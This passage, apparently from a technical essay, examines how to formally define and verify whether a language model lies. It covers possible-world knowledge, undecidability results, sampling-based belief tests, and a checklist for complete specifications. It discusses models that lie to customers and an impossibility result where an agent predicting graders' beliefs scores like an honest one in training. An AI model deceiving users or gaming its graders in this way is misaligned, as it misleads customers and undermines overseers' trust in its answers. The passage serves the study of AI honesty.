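The network is also far too large to include. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, mentions treating the language model as a non-deterministic oracle, a component whose output the description does not determine. If the oracle can return any reply, R contains lies that the real model would never tell. The claim "the model never lies" can then hold only if other software blocks those lies or the model never knows the relevant facts.

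### What no algorithm can decide

The verdicts that use a threshold require probabilities, which make automatic checking harder. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* concerns finite systems in which chance determines each next state. It proves that, when an agent remembers everything it has observed, no algorithm can determine for every such system whether the probability the agent assigns to a fact can ever exceed a given number. Such an algorithm would also solve a problem about probabilistic automata that earlier work had proved undecidable.

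Suppose a model denies that an order has shipped at every turn of a conversation with no maximum length. If a denial is a lie only when the model assigns a probability above 0.99 to the order having shipped, then "this model never lies" means that this probability never exceeds 0.99. No algorithm can decide every claim of this form.

The difficulty remains even if the agent remembers only the time and its current observation. An algorithm that could always determine whether the agent's probability ever equals a given number would solve the Skolem problem, which has been open since the 1930s. The Skolem problem is to determine whether a sequence ever reaches zero when each term is a fixed weighted sum of a fixed number of earlier terms.

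These results rule out a general method for unlimited conversations, but not a proof about a particular system. An algorithm can still decide questions about K without probabilities, even for agents that remember everything. If a service limits the length of its conversations, a program could in principle check every point, so the obstacle for real language models is the size of the tree.

### How recent definitions choose the runs

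Researchers who study lying by language models seldom use K, so they need another way to determine what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model takes to be true. The proposed definitions also depend on a choice of runs, though researchers rarely describe it in those terms.

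Hollinsworth and colleagues accept clear evidence in the context, such as a tool result, as proof of what the model believes. They would therefore count the shop's event as a knowing falsehood, which is also the verdict under the specification where the tool never errs. This standard lets them label a transcript without testing the model that wrote it.

They also accept evidence from other conversations. If part of a prompt gives the model a reason to lie, they remove that part with as small a change as possible. If the model then gives the opposite answer with high probability, they take that answer as its belief. A third kind of evidence is the model's training, if the model could have done well on its training texts only by learning the fact.

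*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly defines a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The test samples five replies at temperature 1. Five matching replies are fairly weak evidence of consistency, because an answer with probability 0.9 appears five times in a row 59% of the time, and one with probability 0.6 does so 8% of the time.

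Tests of this kind vary the prompt or the sampler's draws and keep the world fixed, whereas K varies the world and keeps the local state fixed. An untrained network may trivially know the capital of France under K, but it would almost certainly fail these tests. They are therefore more useful than K for finding out what a model has learned. Their results depend on which prompt counts as neutral and on the sampling rule. With greedy decoding, for example, five replies would match even if two answers were almost equally likely, unless batching changed the output.

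*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable, given what it observes. If the shop's model used the analyst's probabilities, "not shipped" would be dishonest even with a forger in control, because the model would give "shipped" a probability of 0.6 and "not shipped" only 0.4.

Friedl and colleagues count an agent as a whole as honest only if it answers honestly under every possible shift in its environment. Their example is an AI system that answers questions about weather reports, which might come from a hotter country or a station with a jammed wind gauge. This set of shifts corresponds to T. Adding a shift does not change what the agent believes under the others, so it can only make honesty harder.

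Friedl and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem that depends on training covering only some of these shifts. Suppose the people who grade an agent's answers make no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions. An agent that predicts what the graders would believe then gets the same marks in training as an honest one. A training method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may produce either.

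In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), a model is honest if the confidence it states before answering equals the probability that its answer will be correct. The runs are all the replies the model might give to one question under a stated sampling rule. At temperature 1, the shop's model says "shipped" with probability 0.97 after reading S. If the order has shipped, the model is honest when it states 97% confidence, even in the 3% of runs where it then denies the shipment.

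Other measures average over a set of test questions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines an honesty score as the share of suitable examples in which a model's statement matches its belief. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines the probability of lying as the probability that a model with an instruction or incentive to lie fails to give the true answer. The model has a reason to lie in every run, so this figure does not estimate how often a model lies to ordinary customers.

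Some papers specify possible worlds explicitly. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) assumes a set of world states and a model that does not receive the actual state as input. This is close to the setting for K. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) defines a probability space before defining an honest predictor, and notes that the predictor is part of the world it describes.

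*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) completely specifies the runs for a simple case in which agents exchange secrets in two-agent calls. Each run is a sequence of calls with a positive weight, and an agent knows whatever has probability 1. In the proposed design, a language model suggests actions and a separate program blocks any action whose knowledge condition fails. The formal model leaves out free-form messages, so its agents cannot say anything false.

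*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) describes a similar restriction in FIPA-ACL, a language for communication between software agents. An agent may inform another only of what it believes, so every well-formed assertion is sincere. If all runs obey this rule, "no agent lies" is true by construction. To study lying, an analyst has to include runs in which agents assert things they do not believe.

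### What a complete specification must state

For the claim that the shop's model lied, or that it never lies, a complete specification states:

1. Which statement is in question, and which fact it contradicts.
2. Whether a lie requires K or only a degree of knowledge, with the threshold, and whether it also requires intent.
3. What the local state contains, such as the context, the weights or the activations, and what the software removes from it.
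4. What varies between runs, including the state of the world, tool faults and possibly training, with a reason for each possibility left out.
5. How the context depends on the world, for example whether the tool returns N only for unshipped orders and whether customers can insert control tokens.
6. Which choices have no probability, who makes them, what those people can observe and how many attempts they have.
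7. The probabilities of everything else, with the product, users and period that they describe.
8. The sampling rule, including temperature, truncation, the length limit, the source of random numbers and the treatment of server load.
9. Whether the probabilities depend only on what the model has observed or also on what an opponent knows.
10. The token at which to assess the model's knowledge, and how to weight points if the same local state occurs more than once in a run.
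11. For a general claim, the set of points at which it must hold.
12. Which other specifications the analyst tried, and where the verdict changed.
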